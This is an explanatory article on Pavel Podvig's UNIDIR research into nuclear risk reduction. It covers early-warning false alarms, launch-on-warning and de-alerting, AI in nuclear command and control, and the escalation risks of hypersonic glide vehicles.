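# Pavel Podvig's work at UNIDIR on nuclear risk and new technologies

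## What does Pavel Podvig do at UNIDIR?

Pavel Podvig is a physicist and an analyst of Russian nuclear forces. Since 2012 he has been a senior researcher in the weapons of mass destruction programme at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. Most of his writing there is about verification (how states can check each other's promises about weapons) and fissile materials (the highly enriched uranium and plutonium at the core of every nuclear weapon). A smaller part is about how technology can cause a nuclear accident or turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. This work belongs to the field of nuclear risk reduction, which covers measures to make the use of nuclear weapons less likely, whether or not arsenals shrink.

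### The institute

The UN General Assembly passed the resolution founding UNIDIR in December 1979, and the institute dates from October 1980, according to the Union of International Associations' entry *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR)*. It is part of the United Nations but has its own statute. The Secretary-General appoints the director, who has been Robin Geiss since 2021. A board with members from the United States, Russia, China and other countries reviews the work plan and budget. UNIDIR's first priority is to serve UN member states, followed by the UN itself and the people who work on disarmament policy. It offers them research and a place to talk, but has no inspectors and no authority over anyone's weapons.

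Nearly all of UNIDIR's funding comes from voluntary contributions. In 2025 it received 12 million dollars from 44 donors, plus a modest contribution from the UN's regular budget, according to its *Funding and support* page. All five permanent members of the Security Council contributed, so the states whose arsenals Podvig studies help fund his employer. The institute said it needed 16.9 million dollars for 2026. In its yearly report to the General Assembly, UNIDIR (2025) called the funding environment volatile, although more donors had contributed in 2024 than in any earlier year.

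UNIDIR's reports, such as *Closing Pathways to Use* (UNIDIR, 2020), carry a standard notice that the views in them are "the sole responsibility of the individual authors" and may differ from those of the UN, the institute or the sponsors. Podvig's proposals are therefore his own, and publication by UNIDIR does not make them UN policy or mean that any government has accepted them.

### From Moscow to Geneva

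Podvig earned a physics degree at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in 1988 and began working at its Center for Arms Control Studies in 1991. There he edited the book *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, published in Russian in 1998 and in English by MIT Press in 2001. He was at Stanford from 2004 to 2010, where he studied topics including the danger of an accidental missile launch, and has held a post at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security since 2010. UNIDIR hired him as a consultant on nuclear security in 2011 and as a senior researcher in January 2012. The dates from 2004 onward come from his curriculum vitae.

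He also runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, which he started in 1995 and which publishes a website on Russian nuclear policy and weapons. UNIDIR's profile *Pavel Podvig* describes it as his own research project, and its contents are not UNIDIR publications. His work in the two roles is easy to confuse because he writes about related subjects in both. In February 2025, for example, he finished a working paper on Soviet and Russian false alarms. The topic is close to UNIDIR's work on nuclear risk, but the project's list shows that he wrote the paper for Harvard's Managing the Atom programme. His commentaries on Russian policy have also appeared outside UNIDIR, in places such as the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and *Arms Control Today*.

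### What he has published there

Podvig's selected list and his UNIDIR profile, together with two further works on technology, yield thirteen UNIDIR reports, edited volumes and chapters.

Six of his publications deal mainly with verification. The earliest, *Lock Them Up* (2017), written with Javier Serrat, proposed that no shorter-range nuclear weapons be deployed in Europe. The latest, *Verification Without a Treaty* (2025), written with Tamara Patton, examines how a state could prove its good conduct when no agreement obliges it to. Between them came edited volumes on missiles, the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and a field exercise in Switzerland.

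Five of Podvig's UNIDIR publications concern fissile materials. One, from 2020, is about how to end their production on the Korean peninsula. Two from 2024 deal with a fissile material cut-off treaty, a long-proposed ban on making more of these materials for weapons. Podvig reviewed the state of the talks in June and set out a simple version of the treaty in November. He also spoke on the elements of such a treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, in 2018, 2022 and 2025.

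The other two are about technology and escalation. One is a 2017 chapter on accidents in nuclear command and control. The other is a 2019 study of hypersonic weapons, written with John Borrie and Amy Dowler, which UNIDIR published jointly with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Two out of thirteen is a rough measure because his list is a selection, but Podvig left both works off it. None of the thirteen titles mentions artificial intelligence.

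These two works use several terms common in the field. *Nuclear command and control* means the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state decides on and orders nuclear use. The *early-warning system* is the part that detects missile launches, using satellites and radars. A state that has one can adopt *launch-on-warning*, the option of firing its own missiles after it detects an attack and before the attacking missiles land. This option protects missiles that might otherwise be destroyed on the ground, but the state must decide within minutes, relying on sensor data. *Strategic stability* is less precisely defined. Analysts usually mean a situation in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis, and none feels driven to build more weapons. Governments disagree about what undermines it.

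### Four ways to nuclear use

Podvig's colleagues wrote most of the programme's work on nuclear risk. Podvig wrote a chapter for *Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks* (2017), edited by John Borrie, Tim Caughley and Wilfred Wan. Other chapters covered non-state groups, more "useable" nuclear weapons, and what people who look after warheads can learn from safety assessments of nuclear power plants.

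Two years later Wan tried to classify such dangers. He first surveyed existing proposals in *Nuclear Risk Reduction: The State of Ideas* (2019), then published *Nuclear Risk Reduction: A Framework for Analysis* the same year. People had generally divided nuclear use into deliberate and inadvertent. Wan found this too coarse, because a leader who orders a launch in response to a false alarm acts both deliberately and by mistake. He proposed four pathways to nuclear use instead.

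| Pathway | What happens | Examples | Sample remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrinal | A state uses nuclear weapons as its declared policy allows | Reply to a nuclear attack; threat to the state's existence | No-first-use pledges; clearer and narrower doctrine |
| Escalatory | A crisis or conventional war rises to nuclear use | Pre-emptive strike; use on the battlefield | Hotlines; lower readiness; limits on exercises |
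| Unauthorized | Someone uses a weapon without the state's sanction | Rogue officers; terrorists | Better guarding of weapons and materials; outside oversight |
| Accidental | An error leads to use | Technical malfunction; response to a false alarm | Safety features; more control for operators |

Wan draws on Podvig when discussing the escalatory pathway, citing among other things a 2016 article on the blurring line between nuclear and non-nuclear weapons. His historical example is the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. The US Navy dropped depth charges and hand grenades to signal Soviet submarines to surface, but some crews took the signals for an attack. One captain had a nuclear torpedo made ready and, by some accounts, could not reach the General Staff. He decided against firing after consulting his officers. The Americans did not know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, so both sides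 were acting without information that would have made them more careful.

Newer systems can produce the same kind of misreading. Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war and one attacks a satellite to disrupt the other's ordinary military communications. If the satellite also serves nuclear forces, the other side may conclude that the enemy is trying to take away its ability to retaliate, and may feel pressed to act while it still can. Specialists call this mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, targets or warning systems *entanglement*. Wan sees a similar problem in hypersonic glide vehicles, because a defender may not know until very late what they are aimed at or what they carry. A ballistic missile boosts these vehicles, which then glide and manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound.

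Wan wants states to reduce the risk from this pathway by making their behaviour more predictable, raising the threshold for nuclear use, and avoiding crises. They could hold regular talks between militaries, keep battlefield weapons in storage, reach an understanding that nuclear command systems are off limits to cyberattack, or set rules for testing anti-satellite weapons.

States disagree about which measures reduce risk, most clearly about readiness. Taking missiles off high alert gives leaders more time in a crisis and makes a mistaken launch less likely. Critics reply that it weakens deterrence and may tempt an adversary to strike before the weapons are ready again. Wan describes this dispute without settling it, and he generally outlines remedies without comparing them. He thinks they have to be compared region by region.

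The four pathways also overlap, as Wan acknowledges, so the scheme is more useful as a checklist than as a classification. For example, historians dispute whether the submarine captain needed an order from Moscow to fire the torpedo. If he did, firing it would have been unauthorized as well as escalatory.

### New technologies and a new arms race

Wan then edited a larger volume, *Closing Pathways to Use*, which reprinted the framework and applied the idea of risk reduction to the Euro-Atlantic area, Northeast Asia, Southern Asia and the Middle East. Podvig attended the workshop in November 2019 that prepared it but did not write a chapter. One chapter is about technology, and it covers six kinds:

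- missile defences
- hypersonic and other advanced long-range weapons
- anti-satellite weapons
- cyber capabilities
- artificial intelligence, machine learning and autonomy
- lower-yield nuclear weapons

The list is broader than "emerging technology" usually suggests. It includes missile defences and low-yield warheads, which are decades-old ideas, because they too can change what a state expects to gain or lose by waiting.

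In a 2020 press release, *"Drastic Action" Required to Address Increased Risk of Nuclear Weapons Use*, UNIDIR asked states to preserve New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads, and to improve their tools for managing crises. The treaty expired in February 2026.

The programme has since looked at specific sources of tension. In 2021, Wan wrote about how the United States, Russia and China interpret each other's nuclear strategies and, with Andraz Kastelic and Eleanor Krabill, about cyber operations against nuclear systems. Andrey Baklitskiy and Sarah Ruth Opatowski later reported on a retreat for experts, some of them former officials, from the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. UNIDIR's *Nuclear weapons risk reduction* (2026) page lists these papers. Podvig did not write or co-write any of them.

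Podvig was one of the reviewers of *Racing Towards Risk* (Caughley, 2025), written when New START was about to lapse. France, a nuclear-armed state, was among the sponsors. Caughley examined six risks of a three-way arms race between the United States, Russia and China: nuclear war itself, damage to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, weaker deterrence, humanitarian harm, cost, and inadvertent use. He saw little sign yet of the full cycle of action and reaction that marked the Cold War. But the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 410 Chinese warheads in January 2023 and 500 a year later, and parity is harder to define among three states than between two.

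Whether China's growing arsenal calls for a response depends on what one thinks American weapons are for. Caughley reports the view of Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter that the United States needs only enough surviving weapons to do massive damage to both rivals, and that it already has them, so the relative size of the arsenals hardly matters. Size is much more important if the aim is to destroy the other side's weapons before they can be launched, because every new missile is another target. Caughley leans towards restraint, though he points out that threatening cities would grossly violate the laws of war.

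His argument about inadvertent use is simpler. He supposes that more weapons mean more chances for accident and error. That seems reasonable, but a small arsenal on high alert could be more dangerous than a large one in storage. He mentions the effect of artificial intelligence on early warning but treats it as outside his scope.

### What governments propose

The most recent of these reports turns from what researchers recommend to what governments have asked for. Opatowski (2026), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction: An Illustrative Compendium*, went through more than 100 official documents, with proposals made between 2015 and 2024, and sorted the proposals into eight categories:

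1. arms control and disarmament
2. multilateral agreements and commitments
3. crisis prevention and management
4. transparency and confidence-building
5. doctrinal and declaratory measures
6. operational measures
7. technological governance
8. outreach and research

The seventh category is devoted to technology, with separate headings for delivery systems, information technology and artificial intelligence, and space. The proposals on delivery systems come mostly from states without nuclear weapons. Those on emerging technologies come from a wider group and tend to be modest, such as more discussion, an assessment of the dangers, and perhaps a later agreement.

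Technology also appears in the sixth category, under command and control. Opatowski records that Belgium called for keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions, as did France, the United Kingdom and the United States in a joint paper. Several states without nuclear weapons want protection against cyber threats to command systems.

Opatowski tracks how often states raise an idea and does not judge whether it would work. In the sixth category, nuclear-weapon states mention de-targeting, or not aiming missiles at one another, more than any other operational measure. Under a US–Russian declaration of 1994, a missile launched by accident should come down in the open ocean. States without nuclear weapons more often ask for de-alerting, which means taking forces off high readiness so that they can't be launched within minutes. De-targeting limits the damage from an accidental launch but gives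 leaders no extra time to find out whether a warning is false.

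## Why does Podvig doubt that better warning systems make nuclear forces safer?

Podvig argues that improving early-warning systems can make a mistaken launch more likely, because they were built to make launch-on-warning possible, not as safety devices. He makes this case in a short chapter, *Risks of Nuclear Command and Control Accidents* (2017), which draws on work he had been doing since at least 2004. Many experts saw danger in Russia's loss of most of its early-warning radars and satellites after the Soviet Union broke up. They feared that Russia, with reduced coverage, might mistake something harmless for an attack, and some proposed that the United States help repair the network. Podvig disagreed with them.

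### Minutes to decide

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A US president who wanted to fire back before it landed would have at most eight minutes to decide, according to an estimate Podvig cites in the chapter. Detecting the launch, checking the warning and getting an order to the missiles take up the rest. A Russian president would have less time, and in some scenarios could not begin discussing a response before the first missiles arrived.

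Podvig worked out the difference in an earlier article, *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006). American submarines can fire from close to Russian territory, and Russia's radars detect incoming missiles late because they stand near the targets they protect. He assumed, as is usual, that a state wants confirmation from both satellites and radars before it believes a warning.

| | Attack on the United States | Attack on Russia |
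|---|---|---|
| Flight time of a submarine-launched missile | About 25 minutes | About 15 minutes or less |
| Time left once satellites and radars both confirm the attack | 20 to 25 minutes in most scenarios | 15 to 17 minutes, or as little as 10 |

Russia has built new radars since then, but in *Does Russia have a launch-on-warning posture?* (2019) Podvig wrote that the investment had changed nothing fundamental, because the lack of time is due to geography.

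### The false alarms

With so little time, a state has to recognise a false alarm quickly. Operators do this routinely. Most ambiguous signals never get beyond the radar or satellite station, but Podvig looks at the few that have.

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union each fed data from a simulated attack into a live warning system. Podvig describes a Soviet case in his working paper for Harvard, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). In January 1978 the commander of a radar unit in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to show a senior party official how the system worked, but didn't tell his superiors. An apparent Chinese missile attack showed up at every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army called off the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact.

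The American alarms of June 1980 came from a computer chip that cost 47 cents. Podvig reconstructed them from declassified documents in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) constantly sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the lines were working. The faulty chip inserted 2s into that number at random. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed 2 missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. By 2:27 the duty officer had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported a minute later that no sensor had detected anything. Even so, at 2:49 the Pentagon's command centre moved the matter to a higher-level conference, and a flying command post took off in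 the Pacific. The alert ended at 2:58.

NORAD then put its computers back into the faulty configuration to study the error, and on 6 June the false numbers returned. Strategic Air Command again had crews start their engines. It continued its alert for 13 minutes after the other centres ended their conference.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system that had entered service only nine months earlier reported several missiles coming from the United States. The cause was sunlight reflecting off clouds, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false. Podvig thinks the computer had already sent the alert up the chain of command, whereas in the usual version, given by the Arms Control Association, Petrov refused to pass it to Moscow. In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), Podvig praises Petrov's judgement but points out that at least three levels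 of command stood above him, and he is certain that one of them would have recognised the error. This is hard to prove because the Soviet records are thin, though Podvig has found no sign that anyone higher up believed the alarm.

The last case is the research rocket that Norway launched in January 1995, which was larger than any previously launched from the site. Norway had given notice, but the message probably never reached the Russian radar operators. The next day, Russian President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for authorising a launch. Podvig has grown more doubtful about this story. In a 2004 memo, *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, he wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. By 2017 he thought that the military had probably resolved it before it reached the president. In the 2025 paper he adds that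 no disinterested source has confirmed that Yeltsin used the suitcase, and that officials may have demonstrated it to him the day after the launch.

In each of these cases something happened that the system's designers had not expected. Procedures helped, but in most cases somebody also had to use judgement. Podvig regards this as a major vulnerability, because the system is meant mainly to guarantee retaliation and will tend towards it. Engineers can fix a fault once they know about it. They can separate training computers from live ones, for instance, and NORAD changed the format of its message after 1980. But they can't list in advance everything a radar might detect.

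### Are accidents inevitable?

Podvig explains the pattern with a theory by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one failure quickly leads to another, leaving little time to step in. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they happen sooner or later. Extra safety devices cannot rule them out, since each device is one more part that can fail. In *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan concluded that the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals fit this description.

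Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, are more hopeful. They argue that people can run dangerous technology with very few serious errors if they train constantly, build in backups and learn from small mistakes. No false alarm has yet led to a launch, and some of Podvig's own evidence also supports their view. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert, and staff at all but one recognised it as an error.

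Learning from mistakes is harder in nuclear forces, however, because so much is secret. Russia has never published the details of the 1995 incident, so nobody outside can learn from them. Before June 1980, NORAD did not record the false messages that its equipment sent two or three times a year.

The lack of a catastrophe so far does not show which theory is right, since both allow for long periods without one. Perrow's theory also does not specify how often accidents will occur. An accidental launch would count as inevitable whether it happened every hundred years or every ten thousand, but the two rates would call for very different policies. Podvig gives no estimate and says the overall risk is extremely difficult to analyse.

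### Trusting the machine

Podvig argues that a more capable warning system may be more dangerous. A mistaken launch requires both a false alarm and leaders who act on it, so the risk is roughly the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second. Better equipment should produce fewer false alarms, but people will be more likely to believe the ones that remain. In a hypothetical case, if an upgrade halved the number of false alarms but made leaders three times as likely to act on one, the risk would rise by half. Podvig argued in 2006 that the American system might carry the higher overall risk for this reason, even though it makes fewer serious errors.

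The decline of Russia's warning network looked less alarming by this reasoning. The network decayed slowly, so its operators knew what it could no longer detect and learned to distrust it. A sudden foreign-funded repair would have restored their confidence before they knew from experience how well the repaired system worked.

The history partly supports this idea. Petrov rightly distrusted a new and unproven system. In June 1980 American officers gave weight to a display of random numbers even though their own sensors showed no attack. But satellite data helped the Americans recognise their training-tape alarm of November 1979 as false, so a second good sensor can also give people reason to doubt an alarm. Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) applies this point to the Norwegian rocket: with working satellites, Russian commanders could have seen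 at once that no American submarine had fired.

Podvig concedes in the chapter that having no warning at all would also create considerable risk. His earlier answer was that missing information does no harm if a state's procedures don't depend on it. He still takes that view of Russia. In *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system is not in good shape* (2025), he wrote that the apparent loss of several satellites was not necessarily a cause for alarm, because Russia relies less on its early-warning satellites than the United States does. A few days later, in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026), he acknowledged that he might have concluded too early that they were lost.

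### What the new radar saw

Podvig gives an example of an improvement that created a new alarm. At 10:16 a.m. Moscow time on 3 September 2013, while the United States was considering a strike on Syria, a Russian radar at Armavir detected two objects on a ballistic path towards the eastern shore of the Mediterranean. The General Staff's command centre, which controls Russia's nuclear forces, went on high alert. The objects came from an Israeli test of the Arrow missile defence system, in which an aircraft had launched a target missile called Silver Sparrow. Israel had never used this type in a test before, and it flew high enough for the radar to detect, unlike its shorter-range predecessors. The radar was also new, and had begun combat duty in June, according to the *Blog archive* of Podvig's Russian project.

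Without the new radar, Russia would not have detected the test. That supports Podvig's point that a new sensor can create a new way for things to go wrong, but the danger seems to have been small. Podvig calls the test unannounced in the chapter, but a month after the event he had reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Israel notified air traffic controllers and that the Russian military most likely knew of the plan (Podvig 2013). Russia also publicised the launch, to warn against military activity near Syria and to show off its radar.

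11 September 2001 is a better example of how badly events can coincide. Russian bombers were flying towards the United States in an exercise that day. US Strategic Command was holding its own exercise, for which crews had loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft at three bases. NORAD was planning to rehearse its response to a bomber attack from the former Soviet Union. Then terrorists hijacked four airliners. No procedure covered this combination of events. Russia grounded its bombers once it understood the situation, and the Americans cancelled their exercises.

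Podvig expects more such surprises. More states have ballistic missiles than two decades ago, armies use drones and cruise missiles more often, and the United States has worked on long-range conventional weapons, including hypersonic ones, that could look like nuclear missiles to a warning system.

### Hotlines and shared data

Podvig thinks hotlines and launch notifications between nuclear powers are becoming more important, but he doubts that they solve the underlying problem. He thinks they too add complexity and new ways to fail, and that a direct line could make a crisis worse in some scenarios. Almost everyone supports better communication, and Wan's framework for UNIDIR lists hotlines among its remedies.

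Podvig explained his doubts in 2006 using the example of a centre in Moscow where the United States and Russia had agreed in 1998 to share early-warning data, though they never put the agreement into practice. The centre would exist for situations in which one side detects an attack and the other side's data show nothing. In calm times a phone call would clear this up, but in a crisis the side that sees missiles may conclude that the other is hiding them. A proposal to place sensors beside missile silos has a similar flaw, because a silent sensor could mean that nobody has launched or that somebody has tampered with it.

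Podvig gives no case in which a hotline or data exchange made a real crisis worse. His closest example, the Norwegian notice that went astray, is an argument for better channels, and Norway improved its notifications afterwards. His reasoning gives good reason to test such arrangements before relying on them, but little reason to do without them.

### How Moscow planned to respond

The 2017 chapter describes launch-on-warning as apparently still essential to both countries' postures. Podvig's other work makes that doubtful for Russia. He had already written in 2006 that Russian forces could not rely on it in peacetime, and the 2025 paper describes a Soviet procedure designed to wait:

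1. The early-warning system raises an alarm, and the General Staff checks it.
2. The political and military leaders confer over a secure network. They may issue a "preliminary command", which makes a launch physically possible but does not order one.
3. The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
4. The leaders may then order a launch, or decide against it.

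If this is right, then at worst the leadership would have issued the preliminary command in 1983 or 1995. Chatham House also says the 1983 alarm could have led to that command. Podvig now calls the danger of the 1983 incident "somewhat exaggerated". He lists three things that protected the Soviet Union: its decision to retaliate only after an attack, its expectation that a long crisis would come before any nuclear war, and its operators' low opinion of their equipment. The operators' low opinion fits his argument about trust. The decision to wait for an attack suggests that the quality of the warning matters less than how a state plans to use it.

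Podvig acknowledges that his evidence is fragmentary. It comes from memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews, including conversations with Gennady Khromov, an official who worked on Soviet weapons programmes for decades. Russia's current practice is even less certain. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) urged the Russian and American presidents to abandon launch-on-warning together, which implies that Russia still had the option. Russia's 2020 doctrine allows nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking the country or its allies, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that Russia may partly want to keep an attacker uncertain, since the reasons for the old procedure still hold. But he has no doubt that a real move to launch-on-warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

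### Artificial intelligence

Podvig has published little about artificial intelligence. In May 2019 he gave a talk called *Nuclear command and control and AI* at a workshop in New York organised by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and others, but the public record gives only its title and occasion. His views appear in the 2023 post on June 1980, where he says that he had not reviewed the literature. He writes that people already base nuclear decisions on computer-processed information, and that it may not matter much whether AI did the processing. He also writes that humans must stay in the loop, but that the officers of 1980 were in it and still followed their checklists. If their display had shown an AI system's assessment, a call to NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached it. His argument about trust would imply, though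 he does not say so, that an AI system with an excellent record could be more dangerous than a mediocre one.

In their chapter on cyber threats for the same 2017 UNIDIR volume, Patricia Lewis and Beyza Unal warned that early AI and autonomous systems could not yet take account of everything that matters to human judgements about security. They also warned that errors built into these systems might have unforeseen consequences, and that the systems' vulnerabilities could expose nuclear weapons to attack.

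Governments have since focused on who makes the launch decision. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising a nuclear launch (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). The US defence act for fiscal 2025 also calls for a human in the loop, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Neither commitment resolves Podvig's question about the information that person would have.

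### Taking missiles off alert

If haste is the problem, de-alerting is the obvious remedy. Podvig thinks that giving up launch-on-warning and taking missiles off high alert could improve matters dramatically, though people would still make mistakes. He also sees a new danger in a crisis if both sides store their warheads away from their missiles. Each side could watch the other putting warheads back on missiles, and each would have a reason to finish first.

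Podvig found in 2006 that cutting the number of weapons on alert would not be enough. If each side kept only about 500 warheads ready, fewer Russian missiles would survive an American first strike than with the forces of the time, so Russia would feel no safer about waiting. He proposed instead that states keep their whole force off alert most of the time without revealing when. An attacker would have to assume that the force was ready, and a missile that cannot fire is safe from accidental launch whether or not the other side can inspect it. The proposal is odd for a specialist in verification, and he admitted that it would do nothing to build confidence. He said it should be possible to disable land-based missiles without anyone noticing, but did not explain how. He does not repeat the proposal in the 2017 chapter.

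Others think the race to re-alert is avoidable. In a report covered by Common Dreams (2015), a group of American and Russian generals argued that neither country would need to put its missiles back on alert, because both have forces able to survive a first strike. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) wanted the United States to remove rapid-launch options from its plans without waiting for Russia, and to keep them out even in a crisis. Podvig objects to relying on such political decisions because leaders can reverse them within minutes if the technical ability to launch remains.

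Podvig (2014) ends the chapter by arguing that accidents are probably inevitable in nuclear forces as they exist today, and so "the only way to safely operate nuclear weapons is to eliminate them". Sagan had not gone so far. In Podvig's account, Sagan thought that nuclear forces need not be complex and tightly coupled. Podvig accepts that a country could in theory build an arsenal that deters attack and is immune to accidents, but he doesn't believe that the political and military institutions in charge are capable of building one.

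The Soviet procedure he later described somewhat weakens his argument, because in that case a government did choose to wait. Elimination would also carry a risk, since former nuclear powers could race to rebuild their weapons in a crisis, much as states with de-alerted weapons might race to put them back on alert. Podvig does not discuss this risk in the chapter. In the 2025 paper, he still thinks the danger will last as long as the weapons do, but he makes the more modest recommendation of reducing tensions between nuclear-armed states and their reliance on nuclear weapons for political and military goals.

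## How could a hypersonic weapon turn a conventional strike into a nuclear crisis?

A hypersonic strike could set off a nuclear crisis if another country sees the launch but cannot tell where the weapon is going, what it will hit or whether its warhead is nuclear. John Borrie, Amy Dowler and Podvig made this argument in *Hypersonic Weapons* (2019), a joint study by UNIDIR and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

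The idea for the study came from the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, which had warned that new long-range conventional weapons, including hypersonic ones, could "eventually upset strategic stability" and recommended further research. To prepare, UNODA and UNIDIR held an informal meeting of government officials and independent experts, known as a track 1.5 meeting, in Geneva on 12 and 13 November 2018. Many participants thought the states concerned had not adequately explored the weapons' risks or the doctrine for using them, either at home or with each other. Several added that many other governments knew little or nothing about the technology. The meeting's rules forbid revealing who said what, so outsiders can't tell whether these views came from the states building the weapons.

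### What is new about the weapons

The study covers weapons that fly more than 1,000 km at more than five times the speed of sound. Long-range ballistic missiles have done both for decades, but the new weapons can also manoeuvre at that speed.

Manoeuvring could make a missile more accurate. An intercontinental missile typically lands within a few hundred metres of its target, which is close enough for a nuclear warhead, but a conventional warhead has to land within a few metres. A conventional missile that could steer that precisely might destroy distant targets that previously only a nuclear weapon could reliably destroy. Manoeuvring also makes a missile harder to intercept, because defenders cannot predict its path.

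The paper focuses on hypersonic glide vehicles, which are unpowered after a ballistic missile releases them. It covers in less detail warheads that steer only at the end of their flight, which militaries have had since the 1980s. It leaves out hypersonic cruise missiles, whose range is usually under 1,000 km.

Gliders are hard to build because friction heats them during their long flight through the atmosphere. In August 2011 an American test glider, the HTV-2, reached 20 times the speed of sound, then crashed into the ocean after heat damaged its surface.

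### One strike, step by step

Suppose a nuclear-armed state fires a glider with a conventional warhead in a regional war, while another nuclear-armed state watches. From the details in the study, the strike might go like this:

1. Early-warning satellites detect the booster. Radars may detect it too if they stand near the launch point.
2. The glider separates and drops out of view. Satellites may not see it for most of its flight, and it flies too low for distant radars.
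3. Because the glider can turn, the watching state does not know which country it is heading for.
4. A radar near the target detects the glider late in its flight. The defender may now know that it is under attack, but not whether the glider will hit a conventional base or a nuclear one.
5. The glider hits. Until then, the defender has no reliable way to know what kind of warhead it carries.

Uncertainty about where a glider is heading can draw in countries that nobody is attacking. The Congressional Research Service also says, in its *Defense Primer* for members of the US Congress, that a glider's target is harder to predict. The attacker could tell other countries what it is doing, but Borrie, Dowler and Podvig warn that the message might not arrive or might not reassure them.

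Uncertainty about the target within a country is worst where nuclear and conventional forces share a base. This form of entanglement would remain dangerous even if everyone knew that the warhead was conventional, because a defender who thinks the glider is about to destroy some of its nuclear weapons may want to use them first.

Uncertainty about the warhead is the hardest of the three to clear up. The authors imagine an attacker using a single glider to destroy the control system of a missile defence. The attacker would probably choose a conventional warhead, but the defender couldn't confirm that. The authors acknowledge that the same problem exists with cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, but they think gliders make it harder to manage because of how and where states might use them.

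Short decision time does not cause any of these uncertainties, but it makes them harder to resolve. Whether gliders shorten decision time depends on which weapons they replace. A glider or hypersonic cruise missile reaches a target less than 2,000 km away 9 to 11 times faster than a subsonic cruise missile, according to *Hypersonic Weapons and International Law* (Heller, 2026), a paper for the Danish defence ministry. But gliders are no faster than ballistic missiles, and when they replace those, the defender loses time mainly because its radars detect gliders later. A state that wants both satellites and radars to confirm an attack before it responds would get the radar confirmation with little time left.

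Putting gliders on missiles in silos creates a further danger. A state that does this has a small number of valuable weapons at fixed locations, and it may feel pressure to launch them at the first sign of attack. Russia has deployed its gliders this way, but Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that it has about 324 nuclear-armed intercontinental missiles in all. It could therefore still retaliate if it lost the few that carry gliders. The pressure would be greater for a country whose gliders made up much of its force.

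### The arms race with missile defence

The study also describes how gliders and missile defences spur each other's development. The United States began its glider programme in the early 2000s to hit distant targets quickly with conventional weapons. The authors think this probably helped persuade Russia to revive an old Soviet programme, and may have influenced China. American officials then cited the Russian and Chinese programmes as reasons to continue the American one.

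The authors think missile defence gave Russia an even stronger motive. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited such defences. When President Vladimir Putin presented the Avangard glider and other weapons in March 2018, he called them a response to that decision. By June 2018 the US Missile Defense Agency was describing defence against hypersonic weapons as its top priority. Congress provided $75.3 million for it in the 2018 defence act and $120.4 million in the next one. American advocates also used the gliders to argue for missile-tracking sensors in space, which could give Russia and China a reason to build more gliders.

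Putin's explanation is convenient for Russia, and governments rarely have only one reason for building a weapon. The study suggests that technology drove the programmes at least as much as any clear military need. Still, the pattern has continued. Heller reports that the United States is developing an interceptor for gliders and a network of low-orbit tracking satellites. Fulco, in *US-China-Russia Hypersonic Weapons Race Accelerates*, describes a $694 million US Air Force contract for an air-launched hypersonic missile as the latest sign of a three-way race.

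The authors did not think that gliders would upset the overall balance between Russia and the United States. They expected each side to deploy no more than about a dozen, for tasks that other weapons could perhaps do as well. They were concerned about how a crisis might develop, which doesn't depend much on numbers because one misunderstood launch could be enough.

### Testing the argument in Geneva

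On 19 September 2019, UNIDIR and UNODA ran a one-day exercise to see how such crises might unfold. Representatives of 16 governments and seven independent experts took part. *The Implications of Hypersonic Weapons for International Stability and Arms Control*, a report by Borrie and Porras, describes what happened. Podvig helped run the exercise and contributed to the report but did not write it. Dmitry Stefanovich, one of the experts, designed two fictional crises.

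In the first scenario, two nuclear-armed global powers backed rival armed groups in a remote conflict. One of them carried out a conventional strike that only partly succeeded, and might strike again with hypersonic weapons. Another team played a regional power that relied on the area for natural resources, and a fourth played a neighbour with strong conventional forces.

The second crisis was a maritime dispute among five states, three of them nuclear-armed naval powers. One team's submarine sank while secretly watching a rival's warships, and nobody knew whether the sinking was deliberate. Partway through, an unknown attacker launched a cyber operation against one team's military.

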